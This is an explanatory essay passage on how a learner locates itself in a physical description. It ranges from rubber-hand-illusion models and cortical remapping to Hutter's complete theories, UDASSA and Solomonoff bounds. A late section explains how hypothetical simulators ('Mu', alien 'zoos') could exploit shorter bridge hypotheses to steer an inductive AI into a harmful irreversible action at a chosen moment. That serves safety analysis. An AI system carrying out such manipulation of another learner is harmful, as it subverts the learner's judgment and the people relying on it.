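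The model assumes that a person measures the gap between seen and felt taps with a random error of standard deviation $\sigma$. If there is one cause, the true gap is zero. If there are two, it could be anything from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, which was 348 ms in this experiment. The person should then accept the hand as their own whenever the measured gap is smaller than a criterion $k$, where

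$$k^2=\frac{\sigma^2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2)}{\sigma_s^2}\left[2\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\log\frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

The fitted value of $p$ averaged 0.80. The fitted value of $\sigma$ averaged 116 ms in a clear view and 178 ms with the densest specks. With these averages, the formula gives a criterion of 275 ms in a clear view and 417 ms with the densest specks, so someone who can't time the taps well should accept a bigger gap between them. In the rival model, the criterion stays the same however well the person can see.

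The table shows how often people said yes, next to the rates the two models give for an imaginary person who has the average values and answers 8% of trials at random. The fixed criterion is 275 ms.

| Trial | Participants | Criterion that moves | Fixed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taps together, clear view | 93% | 94% | 94% |
| Taps together, densest specks | 95% | 94% | 85% |
| Taps 500 ms apart, clear view | 10–13% | 6% | 6% |
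| Taps 500 ms apart, densest specks | 26–29% | 33% | 14% |

A fixed criterion also does better than this when it is fitted separately. On a measure of fit from 0 to 1, the moving criterion reached 0.62 and the fixed one 0.60. Both models have five free parameters, so their likelihoods are directly comparable. The difference that Chancel and colleagues found corresponds to odds of about nine to one per participant in favour of the moving criterion. That is decent evidence from 15 people whom the experimenters had selected for feeling the illusion, but it doesn't settle the question.

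Even a perfect fit would show only that people's answers follow the rule, not that anything in the brain stores two hypotheses and a probability for each. Botvinick and Cohen had explained the illusion with a connectionist network, in which simple linked units settle into a state where sight, touch and felt position are consistent. Such a network can behave much as the rule predicts without storing separate hypotheses.

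There is no sign of a complexity penalty either. A penalty on description length alone should not depend on the question, but the fitted prior for one cause was 0.83 when participants judged ownership and 0.65 when Chancel and colleagues had the same people judge, in nearly the same setup, whether the taps were simultaneous. The participants did favour one cause over two, as a simplicity prior would, since one cause takes less describing. Chancel and colleagues suggest that the prior is higher for ownership because the rubber hand lies where one's own hand often lies, which makes it a matter of experience. Both priors are far above the true share of synchronous trials in the ownership task, one in seven, but participants got no feedback on their answers, so they had little chance to learn that share.

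The rubber hand illusion breaks as soon as people move their own hand and see the rubber one stay still, so the experimenters asked participants to wiggle their fingers between trials. The shift in where people feel their hand to be lasts longer. When Samad and colleagues had people point to their hidden hand 40 times over four minutes with the rubber hand out of sight, the shift did not shrink. It seems to be a small change in how the brain converts signals from the muscles and joints into a position, rather than a passing mistake about which hand is which.

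### Expectation and suggestion

All of this relies on people's reports, and participants who guess what the experimenter hopes for may report it, or even come to feel it. Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, gave 353 students the illusion and a test of hypnotisability, the ability to have experiences that somebody suggests, such as hearing a sound that isn't there. Each extra point on the five-point hypnotisability scale went with a rise of 0.57 on the seven-point illusion scale, and this relationship accounted for about 9% of the differences between people's illusion ratings. The researchers also tried to change expectations by telling one group that the illusion would be stronger when the brushes were out of step. The students didn't believe it, so the study could not test whether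 expectations cause the illusion.

Hypnotisability predicted ratings of the rubber hand illusion just as well when the brushes were out of step as when they were in step. Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, took this as a sign that suggestible people give higher ratings to everything. When they subtracted each student's out-of-step rating from the in-step one, the relationship disappeared. The data were 5.7 times more probable if there was no relationship than if there was one. The least suggestible quarter of the students also reported the illusion, and more strongly when the strokes matched.

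In a published reply, Lush and Seth (2022) objected that the subtraction doesn't remove expectations, because people expect more from matching strokes. Highly suggestible participants could meet that expectation by having the experience, and the others by choosing the answer that seems right, so the difference between conditions would be the same for both groups. They raised the same objection to skin conductance and felt position, since people can guess those results too. On the one statement that mentions ownership, their analysis predicted clear agreement only from the most hypnotisable 31%.

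Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, reanalysed the same data, including the expectations that students had stated beforehand. Whether the strokes matched had two to three times the effect of hypnotisability or expectation. An independent experiment by Fiorio, Modenese and Cesari (2020), in *The rubber hand illusion in hypnosis*, supports this finding. Their 21 highly hypnotisable participants reported more ownership overall than the 19 who were hard to hypnotise, but matching strokes raised both groups' ratings by similar amounts. Neither result fully resolves Lush and Seth's objection, because a rating given beforehand may not capture what a person comes to expect while watching the brushes.

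A stronger test changes something whose effect participants can't easily guess. In *Parietal alpha frequency shapes own-body perception*, D'Angelo, Lanfranco and colleagues (2026) targeted the alpha rhythm, a wave of electrical activity in the brain that repeats roughly ten times a second. On one theory, two signals that fall within the same wave seem to belong together. The researchers passed a weak alternating current over the parietal cortex, at the upper back of the head, of 30 people while the robots tapped. On different days the current ran at 8 cycles a second, ran at 13, or was a sham. Under the sham, the spread of timing gaps at which participants still felt ownership was 165 ms. The slow current widened it to 208 ms and the fast one narrowed it to 138 ms. When the researchers fitted the causal model, a change in the timing error $\sigma$ explained these shifts better than a change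 in the prior $p$.

Participants are unlikely to have known which current should make them more tolerant. Expectation probably adds to the ratings, and researchers still dispute how people come to report ownership. The dependence on timing looks reliable, and it is the result that matters for a theory of how a brain matches its signals to the world. As with Teller's linking propositions in vision science, the weakest step is inferring an experience from a report.

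### Inverting goggles and the value of acting

The illusion starts within seconds and ends when the person wiggles their fingers, but learning a new mapping for a whole sense takes longer. In the 1890s the American psychologist George Stratton covered one eye and wore lenses over the other that turned the scene upside down. The longer of his two experiments lasted eight days. At first he reached the wrong way for things. By the end he moved about easily, and the scene sometimes seemed the right way up, mostly while he was busy doing something. Later accounts exaggerated this into a claim that the world looks upright again to anyone who wears such goggles long enough.

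David Linden and colleagues tested the claim that people adapt to inverted vision by coming to see the world upright again in *The myth of upright vision* (1999). Four people wore inverting prisms or mirrors for six to ten days. They soon learned to act competently, but none reported that upright vision had returned. They also judged bumps and hollows from shading, which depends on an image's orientation, and their judgments showed that they still saw the image inverted. Brain scans showed no change in how the early visual areas lay out the scene.

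The evidence here went against Stratton's more famous claim, but a theory of bridge hypotheses doesn't need that claim. If an engineer mounts the robot's camera upside down, the robot needs a new rule linking pixels at the bottom of the frame to objects near the ceiling, and new predictions about how raising its arm will change the frame. It has no reason to reorder its pixels. The four people seem to have done something similar, keeping the old format of their data but changing how they linked it to objects and movements.

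Moving about helps with this kind of learning. Richard Held and Alan Hein showed this in 1963 with ten pairs of kittens kept in the dark except during sessions in a small carousel. One kitten of each pair walked and pulled the other round in a basket, so both had much the same view. The walkers developed normal reactions, such as stretching out their paws as a surface came near. The riders developed them only after a couple of days of walking freely in the light. Riding may also have made them less attentive, so lack of control over what they saw may not fully explain the difference. But the result is what one would expect from the covered lens, because a kitten that moves itself can check which changes in its view follow from its own decisions, and a passenger can't.

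### New senses through old nerves

In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a chair for blind people with a 20-by-20 grid of vibrating points in its back. A television camera controlled the points, so a bright patch in the scene made a patch of skin vibrate. With practice, people learned to tell lines apart and then to recognise common objects, such as a cup or a telephone. They had to work the camera themselves. While it stayed still, they felt patterns on their backs, but once they could aim it, they began to perceive the objects as being in front of them.

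The skin, the nerves and presumably the raw sensation were the same in both stages. The users had learned a rule for inferring things about the room from a buzz on the left shoulder blade. They learned it by noticing how the buzz changed when they turned the camera.

In experiments published in 2015, Maria Dadarlat, Joseph O'Doherty and Philip Sabes trained monkeys to reach for an unseen target using signals that bypassed the sense organs. Electrodes delivered pulses to the part of the cortex that handles touch and limb position, in a pattern that depended on where the target lay relative to the hand. The monkeys could not interpret the pulses at first. During training, a field of moving dots on a screen carried the same information, and after enough reaches with both signals the monkeys could find the target from the pulses alone. They learned the new signal by matching it to a familiar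 one, much as physicists calibrated new thermometers against old ones.

The monkeys also learned how much to trust the new signal. The best way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by one over its variance. If the dots locate the target to within 1 cm and the pulses to within 2 cm, the dots should count four times as much, and the combined estimate is good to about 0.9 cm. When both signals were available, the monkeys' reaches were about as precise as this rule allows, so they had learned how reliable the pulses were as well as what they meant. A learner whose bridge rule included an error rate, like the robot's 2% rate of misread voltages, would do the same. Learning this doesn't require explicit hypotheses, because a system that keeps adjusting its connections to reduce its reaching errors could end up with the same weights.

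In a more drastic experiment, reported in 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur rewired one side of the brain in newborn ferrets. They diverted nerve fibres from the eye into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. They then trained the ferrets to respond in one way to sounds and in another to lights. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, the ferrets gave the response for lights. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less well than with normal vision. After the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to lights that only the rewired side could detect, but still responded to sound.

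### How much of the mapping is fixed

The rewired ferrets are the standard evidence that cortex can take on almost any job if it gets the right input. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that they are weaker evidence than that. On their definition, a patch of cortex has reorganised only if it gets a new input and performs a new computation, and both affect behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex got a new input, and some of its cells came to prefer lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. But an animal doesn't need those preferences to detect a light. The original researchers suggested that primary sensory areas may perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer add that the new connection was made by surgery, and that no brain would have made it by itself.

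The visual cortex of people blind from birth becomes active when they read Braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the back of the head, where the visual cortex lies, doubled the errors of Braille readers. Pulses there disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that normally handles touch from the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were only helping to process touch. The pulses may have disrupted language instead.

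Another of their cases concerns the mouse cortex, where each whisker has its own small cluster of cells. After a stroke destroyed one cluster, no additional cells nearby began responding to its whisker. Some neighbouring cells had responded to that whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger, but only when the experimenters plucked all the other whiskers, leaving the mouse dependent on that one. On this account, the brain adapts by strengthening connections that its anatomy already supplies, never by creating new ones.

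Researchers disagree most about how the brain's map of the body changes after the loss of a limb. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* (2014) presents the case for large changes. When monkeys lost one finger, the areas for the neighbouring fingers spread by no more than about 2 mm. When other monkeys lost all feeling from an arm, the area for the face appeared to take over the arm's whole territory, a distance of 10 to 14 mm. *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020) argues against this interpretation because the face produces a much weaker response in the invaded territory than in its own, and much of the change comes from inputs that already existed.

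Both sides had been comparing amputees with other people, but Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before a planned amputation and again for up to five years afterwards. In the scanner they moved their fingers one at a time, and after the operation they did the same with their phantom fingers, which all three still felt. Their stump muscles contracted, showing that they were really attempting the movements. A program trained on the earlier scans to tell the fingers apart could still do so with the later ones. Its accuracy was 90% after a year and a half for one person, 89% after six months for another, and 67% after five years for the third, who had already had trouble moving the hand before the operation. The brain area for the lips did not spread into the area for the hand.

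Three people is a small sample, and in two of them the finger patterns had become somewhat less distinct by the last scan. But 26 people who had lost an arm, on average more than 23 years earlier, had similar maps. Childhood may be different, as Schone and colleagues note that other researchers have found remapping in children. *Rubber Hands Feel Touch, but Not in Blind Individuals* (Petkova, Zetterberg and Ehrsson, 2012) also suggests that early experience shapes how the brain uses touch to form a sense of the body. In its version of the illusion, which needs no sight, blindfolded participants stroked a rubber hand with one hand while an experimenter stroked their other hand in synchrony. Twelve sighted people felt that they were touching their own hand, but ten people with severe visual impairment or blindness from birth did not.

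People and monkeys can learn what a signal means without any change in the layout of the cortex that first receives it, so stable cortical maps are compatible with all the results of the goggle, vibrating-chair and electrode experiments. Stable maps do suggest that adult brains choose from a limited stock of mappings. A machine has the same limit if its prior leaves out most bridge rules.

Some of what a person knows doesn't affect the mapping. The three amputees knew that the hand was gone, and they still felt its fingers. Participants in the rubber hand illusion know that the hand in front of them is rubber, but many still feel that it is theirs. A learner with a single probability distribution over worlds and bridges would let any belief about one affect the other, whereas a brain seems to have some bridge rules that its beliefs about the world can't change. This helps people with a new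 artificial limb, because they can feel that the limb is theirs while knowing that it is artificial. In *Feeling (in)complete* (2026), researchers touched an artificial leg and the stump of a participant's own leg at the same time, and about four in five participants felt that the artificial leg was theirs, compared with about one in three when the touches were out of step.

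## The cost of locating the observer in a physical description

The participants in these experiments had only a few candidates for their own hand or leg. A learner that starts from a description of the whole universe has to find its own sensors within it. The location cost is the number of bits needed to specify where those sensors are, including the code that reads the learner's data from that place. Under a simplicity prior, this cost affects how strongly a learner should believe in large worlds, where any one observer is harder to find.

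### Short theories that predict nothing

Describing everything can take fewer bits than describing one thing. Schmidhuber's *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997) imagines a "Great Programmer" whose program runs every computable universe. The program works through an alphabetical list of all possible programs, giving the first every second step of computation, the second every second remaining step, and so on. The twentieth gets about one step in a million, but it keeps getting steps, so each computable universe eventually reaches every moment of its history.

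This program fits into a few lines of code, while a program for one particular universe is usually far longer. In a world with simple laws where each new state depends partly on a random coin toss, a program for one history of a billion tosses has to store about a billion bits, because random tosses almost never have a shorter description. A program that runs through every possible sequence doesn't need to store any tosses.

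The theory that everything happens has a shorter description than any ordinary physics. But it can't predict the robot's next camera frame, because every possible frame follows the frames so far in some universe.

Three years later Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, asked "In which universe am I?" Let $h(x)=1$ if universe $x$ contains a particular observer, and 0 otherwise. Bayes's rule makes the probability of being in $x$, given that $h(x)=1$, proportional to the prior probability of $x$. With a prior that favours short programs, observers should expect to find themselves in a universe with a short program. But $h$ does not specify where in the universe the observer is, and a large universe may contain the same observer's memories in several places with different futures.

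### Hutter's complete theories

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, added the missing part, the information needed to locate the observer. One of his examples, even simpler than the Great Programmer, joins the list of natural numbers in binary (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on) into one endless string, which contains every finite string of bits. If a huge film file could record the whole history of our universe, the string would contain that file, so the short program that prints the string would be a perfect theory of everything. But making a prediction with it would require knowing where in the string our universe is. The file, read as a binary number, is in the list, and its position there is that same number, so specifying the position takes as many bits as the file. Hutter calls such a theory a theory of nothing.

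A complete theory, in his terms, is a pair of programs. The first, $q$, generates a universe. The second, $s$, takes that universe as input and prints an observer's data. Hutter uses a video camera as the observer, and $s$ contains its position, its orientation and the limits of what it can record, which makes $s$ a bridge rule. Among the pairs whose output matches all the data so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest

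$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s).$$

This gives each bit of the physical theory the same weight as each bit of the bridge hypothesis. If a theory yields only probabilities, Hutter adds $|\log_2 P(o)|$, the number of bits needed to record the observations $o$ given those probabilities.

The string of all numbers now has a much longer total description than a theory of our universe alone, because its $s$ has to contain the whole film file. The total for Schmidhuber's program is longer only by the fixed length of the code that runs every program, because its $s$ has to specify our universe's program. Hutter considers Schmidhuber's theory the borderline between sane and insane theories.

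The move from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy illustrates the rule with real theories. An Earth-centred model describes the sky more or less as astronomers see it, so its $s$ is simple. A Sun-centred model needs an $s$ that converts orbits round the Sun into positions seen from a moving planet. Suppose that the Earth-centred model takes 900 bits for its many circles and 50 for its $s$, and that the Sun-centred one takes 500 and 200 (the figures are invented). The Sun-centred model needs 400 fewer bits for the physics and 150 more for $s$, so its total is 250 bits shorter. Hutter also penalizes each model for the planetary positions it gets wrong, which favours the Sun-centred model further, since Kepler's version of it was more accurate.

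Hutter then estimated how many bits it takes to locate a person in the modern universe. He put the number of stars that have ever existed at about $3\times10^{22}$. A program that simulates the universe can list them in order of birth, and specifying the Sun's position in that list takes 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. For comparison, he guessed that a plain program for the standard model of particle physics with gravity would take about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. Doubling the number of stars adds only one bit to the location. Because the location takes so few bits, he thinks physicists were right to accept theories that put us at a random spot in an enormous universe.

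### A rough count

Hutter's index works only if the program can recognise a star, a planet and a person. Coordinates avoid that requirement. The observable universe has a volume of about $3.6\times10^{80}$ cubic metres, so specifying one cubic metre takes $\log_2(3.6\times10^{80})\approx 268$ bits. About $4.4\times10^{17}$ seconds have passed since the Big Bang, so specifying one second takes another 59 bits, for a total of 327.

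A robot needs more precision, but this adds only about 75 bits. Narrowing the cubic metre down to a memory cell a tenth of a micrometre across takes 70 bits, and narrowing the second down to one frame of video takes 5, so the total is about 400.

The program has now located a place and a time, but to produce a percept it still needs code that turns the fields there into pixels and follows the camera when the robot walks. Nobody has written this code in terms of fundamental physics, so nobody knows whether it would take hundreds of bits or many thousands. It could be far longer than the coordinates.

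A cleverer description may shorten the first part. Coordinates take the same number of bits for every place, but nearly all of the universe is empty space, and cameras are rare. If the only cameras in the observable universe are on Earth, and there are a hundred billion of them, the instruction "take camera number $n$" needs only about 37 bits for the number. The program must also define "camera" in terms of fields, but the code that reads the pixels probably needs much of that definition anyway. Such a description is shorter only if the observer is somewhere unusual. A cubic metre of empty space that differs from the others only in the random arrangement of its few atoms will generally take about 268 bits to locate, however one describes it.

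A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post about attacks on ideal predictors, suggested using the agent's own source code as a landmark that takes fewer bits to specify. If hypotheses can refer to that code in few bits, "find the place where this source code exists" is a short instruction. A robot's code may run to millions of bits, so very few other places will match it by accident. The instruction also requires a test for whether a piece of matter contains or runs a given program, and the bits needed for that test must be counted too.

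### From a cost to a probability of being someone

Hutter uses the location cost to choose between theories. In 1998 Wei Dai used it on a mailing list to address how likely one is to be any particular observer when many exist. People now call his proposal UDASSA, for "universal distribution" and "absolute self-selection assumption". According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

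Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, states this idea briefly. Finney uses the universal distribution, Solomonoff's prior over strings of symbols, to give a weight to every pattern of information. One moment of a person's experience, coded as bits, is such a pattern, and people should expect to be observers with a high weight. Finney strongly suspected that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer from it. The two parts are Hutter's $q$ and $s$, but the output is a single moment instead of a lifelong stream of data.

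Two people with indistinguishable experiences therefore need not be equally likely to be "you". If one takes ten more bits to locate, that person has about a thousandth of the other's weight. The UDASSA wiki page calls this consequence "pretty crazy", since a person's weight could change as they walk about. The weighting does have a benefit in an infinite universe with infinitely many copies of an observer. Equal probabilities for the copies can't add up to one, but giving less and less weight to copies that take more bits to locate keeps the total finite.

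The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the proposal in 2021 and was sceptical. In one of his examples, a million people named Joe wake up in identical white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. If the shortest way to pick out a Joe is to give his room number in binary, room 1 takes one digit and room 10 takes four. Carlsmith's imaginary computer reads three symbols, so each extra digit divides the weight by three, and a Joe should think himself 27 times more likely to be in room 1 than in room 10. Carlsmith saw no reason why the length of a room number should matter to who one is.

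He also objects, more generally, that nobody knows what the shortest descriptions are. They might use room numbers, or the hats people wear, or something no human would think of, and which ones are shortest depends on the choice of universal computer. Even the division into a universe part and an observer part is an assumption, because the shortest program might mix the two, for instance by reusing the code for the laws as coordinates. He therefore thinks that most claims about what UDASSA implies in a particular case are guesses.

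Carlsmith also wondered why, on this view, he isn't a quark, since a readout that takes raw bits from some simple physical object should be shorter than one that extracts what a person sees. He acknowledged that rival theories of self-location don't explain this either. A robot can ignore the question because it already has its pixels and can rule out any readout that fails to produce them. The objection about the choice of computer is harder for the robot to avoid. If two places in the world contain exactly its data, its percepts so far fit both equally well, and the designers' programming language determines which one it considers more likely.

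Dai himself gave up UDASSA, for reasons he collected in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*. In his example, a mad scientist holds a prisoner in a computer simulation and throws a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist immediately makes 90 more copies of the prisoner. The prisoner then guesses whether the die shows 0, and a correct guess earns money for the prisoner's family. All copies run the same program, so they give the same answer. There are 91 copies if the die shows 0 and one copy for each of the other nine results, so if every copy counts equally, the prisoner should be 91% sure that it shows 0. But answering "not 0" earns the money in nine cases out of ten. Dai concluded that the prisoner should care about the outcomes in the world, regardless of how many copies each contains.

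A commenter questioned the 91%. Under Solomonoff induction, a hypothesis has to specify which copy it is about, and picking out one copy among 91 takes about 6.5 bits. Each copy then has a ninety-first of the weight of its world, and the probability of a 0 remains 10%. Finney, however, held that exact copies do add weight. Who is right depends on whether the shortest programs number the copies or can locate each one in as few bits as a single prisoner would take, so Carlsmith's objection applies here too.

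### Testing a cosmology together with our place in it

Physicists faced the same problem in cosmology and addressed it without counting bits. *Science in a Very Large Universe* (Srednicki and Hartle, 2009) starts from the fact that a large enough universe will contain exact copies of everything humanity knows, including its instruments and records. From our data, we can be sure only that at least one copy exists. Almost every theory makes this nearly certain in a very large universe, so the data can't help us choose between theories.

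Srednicki and Hartle therefore distinguish between third-person predictions, about what the universe contains, and first-person predictions, about what we will see. Getting from one to the other takes what they call a xerographic distribution, a set of probabilities $\xi_A$ that we are the copy at location $A$. The probability that we will observe $q$ is then

$$P(q)=\sum_A \xi_A\,P(q\text{ at }A).$$

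The sum over locations has the same form as the sum over states for a bridge hypothesis. A theory $T$ together with a distribution $\xi$ is called a framework, and updating applies to frameworks, with separate priors for $T$ and $\xi$.

They illustrate this with a toy universe that goes through a series of cycles, each red or blue. Every cycle has the same probability of containing an observer. In one theory all cycles are red, and in the other only some are. We see red. Suppose there are 100 cycles, each contains an observer with probability one half, and 10 cycles are red in the second theory. The table gives the probability of our data under each framework.

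| | All cycles red | Ten cycles red |
|---|---|---|
| At least one observer sees red | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| We are equally likely to be any observer | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| We are equally likely to be any observer who sees red | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The mere existence of somebody who sees red hardly favours either theory. If we assume that we could be any observer, seeing red favours the all-red theory by a factor of ten. But that advantage disappears if supporters of the ten-red theory assume that we are among the observers who see red. A location assumption can make a poor theory fit our observations, much as a complicated colour code can make simple laws fit them, and only the prior on $\xi$ limits this. If the narrower assumption takes four more bits to state, its prior is 16 times smaller, which more than cancels the tenfold gain.

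Srednicki and Hartle want to test the usual assumption that we are typical observers, and describe a case in which it fails. In some cosmologies the universe lasts forever, and random fluctuations occasionally assemble a brain with false memories, known as a Boltzmann brain. Over infinite time, infinitely many of these brains would have exactly our data, while only a few observers with our data would have the history they remember. If we are typical, we are almost certainly fluctuations, our next observations should be chaotic, and no science could follow from the framework. If we assume instead that we live soon after the Big Bang, the framework makes definite predictions, and each one that comes true supports the assumption.

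Srednicki and Hartle had to choose that distribution by hand. Carlsmith reports that some of UDASSA's supporters hope it will follow automatically from the number of bits needed to locate each observer. Plain coordinates suggest how this might work. Specifying a date in our era takes 59 bits, while specifying a date a thousand decimal digits long takes more than 3,000. There are vastly more brains at such dates, but the total weight of all those places and times is limited, and only a minute fraction of them contain a brain with our memories. This could still fail if some short program locates fluctuated brains directly.

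### How quickly a learner pays

An obvious reply is that a few hundred or even a few thousand bits of location cost hardly matter, because a learner with a camera receives millions of bits a second. The limit that Solomonoff proved on the total error of his method makes this precise. Let $M_t$ be the probability that the method gives to the next bit being 1, $\mu_t$ the true probability, and $K(\mu)$ the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. Then the total expected squared error, over all time, satisfies

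$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}E\big[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu).$$

If the true program is 1,000 bits long, the sum of the learner's expected squared errors is at most about 347. An error of one half adds a quarter to this sum, so the learner can expect to make errors that large fewer than 1,400 times. The 400 bits for finding the robot's memory cell add at most 139 to the sum.

When the true program is deterministic, the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. The weights of all programs initially sum to at most 1. The learner makes a mistake when most of the remaining weight is on the wrong bit, and each mistake eliminates at least half of that weight. The true program is never eliminated, so the total can't drop below its weight, $2^{-1000}$. The total can therefore halve at most a thousand times, which limits the learner to a thousand mistakes.

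Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who developed infra-Bayesian physicalism together, don't find this reassuring. They first argue that longer descriptions slow practical learners far more than Solomonoff's ideal one. In their example, an agent gets a reward for typing the right password and may try again after each failure. A password of 20 binary digits takes only 20 bits to describe, but an agent may need up to 1,048,576 attempts to find it, and each extra digit doubles the number. This is consistent with Solomonoff's bound, because a predictor that always forecasts "no reward" is almost never wrong, even though it doesn't have the password. A practical learner also has to spend computing time on every hypothesis it considers, and longer descriptions mean more hypotheses.

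Finding a bridge hypothesis is like guessing a password only when a partly correct hypothesis predicts no better than a completely wrong one. With a camera, a hypothesis that gets half the pixels right predicts better than one that gets none right, so the learner can improve it step by step. The rule connecting a robot's decisions to its motors could be more like a password, if nothing moves until the whole rule is right.

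Their second answer is that the bridge may well be longer than the laws of physics. People favour simple hypotheses because they expect the world to have simple laws. If most of a hypothesis's length is bridge, the true hypothesis is not simple, and the prior helps the learner less than they expect. For example, a readout attached to a clump of dust in outer space takes about as many bits as one attached to the robot's computer. A learner therefore starts out considering it about as plausible that it is the dust as that it is the computer, and needs data to learn otherwise. If Hutter's guess of 16,000 bits for the laws is right, the coordinates alone are far shorter than the laws, so whether the bridge is longer depends on the length of the code that reads pixels from fields.

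The third answer concerns events that are simple in the learner's data and complicated in the world. If somebody throws a towel over the robot's camera, every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that the world follows ordinary physics until the first entirely black frame and then does something quite different. If a program can express this exception in 15 bits, the hypothesis starts out 32,768 times less probable than ordinary physics, and nothing the robot sees before the first black frame can lower the odds further. Many such exceptions are possible, each with a different sequel, and their probabilities add up. Stating the same exception in physical terms would mean specifying which lens, at which place in the universe, has to go dark for the laws to change, and specifying that location again takes several hundred bits.

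Kosoy and Appel object that covering a camera should not make anyone doubt physics. Dividing the program into $q$ and $s$ doesn't remove the problem, because the exception can be part of $s$. If one black frame passes without incident, that refutes every exception tied to the first black frame, but not those tied to the second or to an hour of darkness. Odds of one in tens of thousands are a nuisance when a towel covers the camera, but they would be more serious for a machine that makes irreversible decisions and has never seen the relevant event before.

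### Worlds with cheaper bridges

The description length needed to locate an observer also gives another agent a way to influence the learner. Christiano raised this problem for Solomonoff induction, and Kosoy and Appel illustrate it with two superintelligent agents. Kappa is a learner of the separated-agent kind in our universe. Mu lives in a purely hypothetical universe and wants to affect ours. Mu can run simulations of Kappa's surroundings that send Kappa's data to a place in Mu's world that is very easy to locate. The hypothesis "I am in Mu's simulation" then has a much shorter bridge than the true hypothesis. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until a moment Mu chooses. The simulation then departs from reality, and Kappa, confident that it is being simulated, takes an irreversible step that suits Mu.

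The simulated world needs extra code, so the question is whether it saves enough on the bridge to make up for this. Here is an invented account in bits for the robot:

| | The robot's own world | A simulators' world |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the outermost world | 16,000 | 1,000 |
| Which physics the simulators run | none | 16,000 |
| Which stream of data | 400 | 50 |
| Code that reads the data | 2,000 | 100 |
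| Total | 18,400 | 17,150 |

The simulators need fewer bits in the third row because they can guess which streams matter. As *Some problems with making induction benign* describes, they can reason that somebody feeds the data they want to imitate to a powerful predictor, while Solomonoff induction can't take that fact about itself into account. They therefore only have to choose among a limited number of streams, whereas an honest program has to specify one place in the whole universe. With these figures, the simulation hypothesis is 1,250 bits shorter, which makes it $2^{1250}$ times more probable. If the code that reads pixels from fields took 500 bits instead of 2,000, the hypothesis describing the robot's own world would be 250 bits shorter. Nobody knows the real length of that code, so nobody can calculate which hypothesis would be more probable.

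The error bound doesn't rule the attack out. If the true hypothesis is 1,250 bits longer than the simulation hypothesis, the learner may make many serious mistakes before it gives the true hypothesis more weight, and the simulators can choose when to cause them. A learner that has forecast accurately for years could still be wrong when accuracy matters most.

Carlsmith is unsure that any of this counts against the universal distribution. He points out that anyone who prefers simple explanations might have to conclude that they live in a simulation, and that simulators would consider more than program length, such as how much computing the simulation takes and their reasons for running it. Kosoy and Appel note that the attack needs Kappa to predict Mu's motives in some detail. A learner that can't work out what distant simulators would want is less vulnerable to the attack, which suggests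 that the danger grows with the learner's ability.

*Some problems with making induction benign* argues that better self-location wouldn't be enough to make induction benign. A naturalized inductor, which knows that it is a physical thing, might dismiss simulations as unreal. But aliens could build real planets resembling Earth, called zoos in the post, with real inductors on them that receive our data. If the zoos outnumbered the natural Earths, an inductor that considered itself equally likely to be any of its physical copies would conclude that it was probably in a zoo, where the aliens could control what happened next.

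The post discusses giving more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but this requires knowing which parts of the universe are important before doing any induction. It also discusses Schmidhuber's speed prior, which favours worlds that take less computation. This would count against zoos, since a zoo needs a whole civilisation around it. The post argues that this probably wouldn't work, because a short, fast program could reason abstractly about the chance that Earth is in a zoo without simulating one. A commenter objected that the program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what data they would send.

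Another commenter thought the conclusion might be rational. If aliens have probably made copies of somebody, that person should take seriously the possibility of being one. But if the original's choices matter far more than the copies' choices, the person should act as the original would, and an agent with the right goals would do this without any special weighting. The same commenter saw that the difficulty then lies in getting the goals right. A machine that learns its goals by watching a human teacher has to predict the teacher, so simulators who can distort its predictions can also distort its goals.

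Kosoy and Appel treat the attack as a fault in how separated-agent learners handle bridges. Mu gains an advantage only because a hypothesis's bridge adds to its description length and Mu can offer a shorter one. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis contains no bridge to shorten, because the agent works out from the physical description which computations the world runs, including its own.

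## When a physical world runs the agent's computation

A learner can locate itself by its own source code instead of by coordinates, using the rule "I am wherever this program is running". This rule still works after somebody carries the robot to another building. But a description of particles and fields doesn't list the running programs, so the robot needs a test for whether a given piece of matter runs a given program. Philosophers call this relation "implementation", and they have argued about it for decades because almost everything passes the most obvious test.

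### A rock that runs every program

The obvious test for whether matter runs a program is what *Physical Computing* (2022) calls the simple mapping account. It requires a mapping from states of the matter to states of the program, under which the matter's changes mirror the program's steps. The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked this test in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). His theorem concerns finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state comes next. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the version for automata without input or output, according to which any ordinary object that interacts with its surroundings goes through any chosen number of steps of any such automaton, in any stretch of time.

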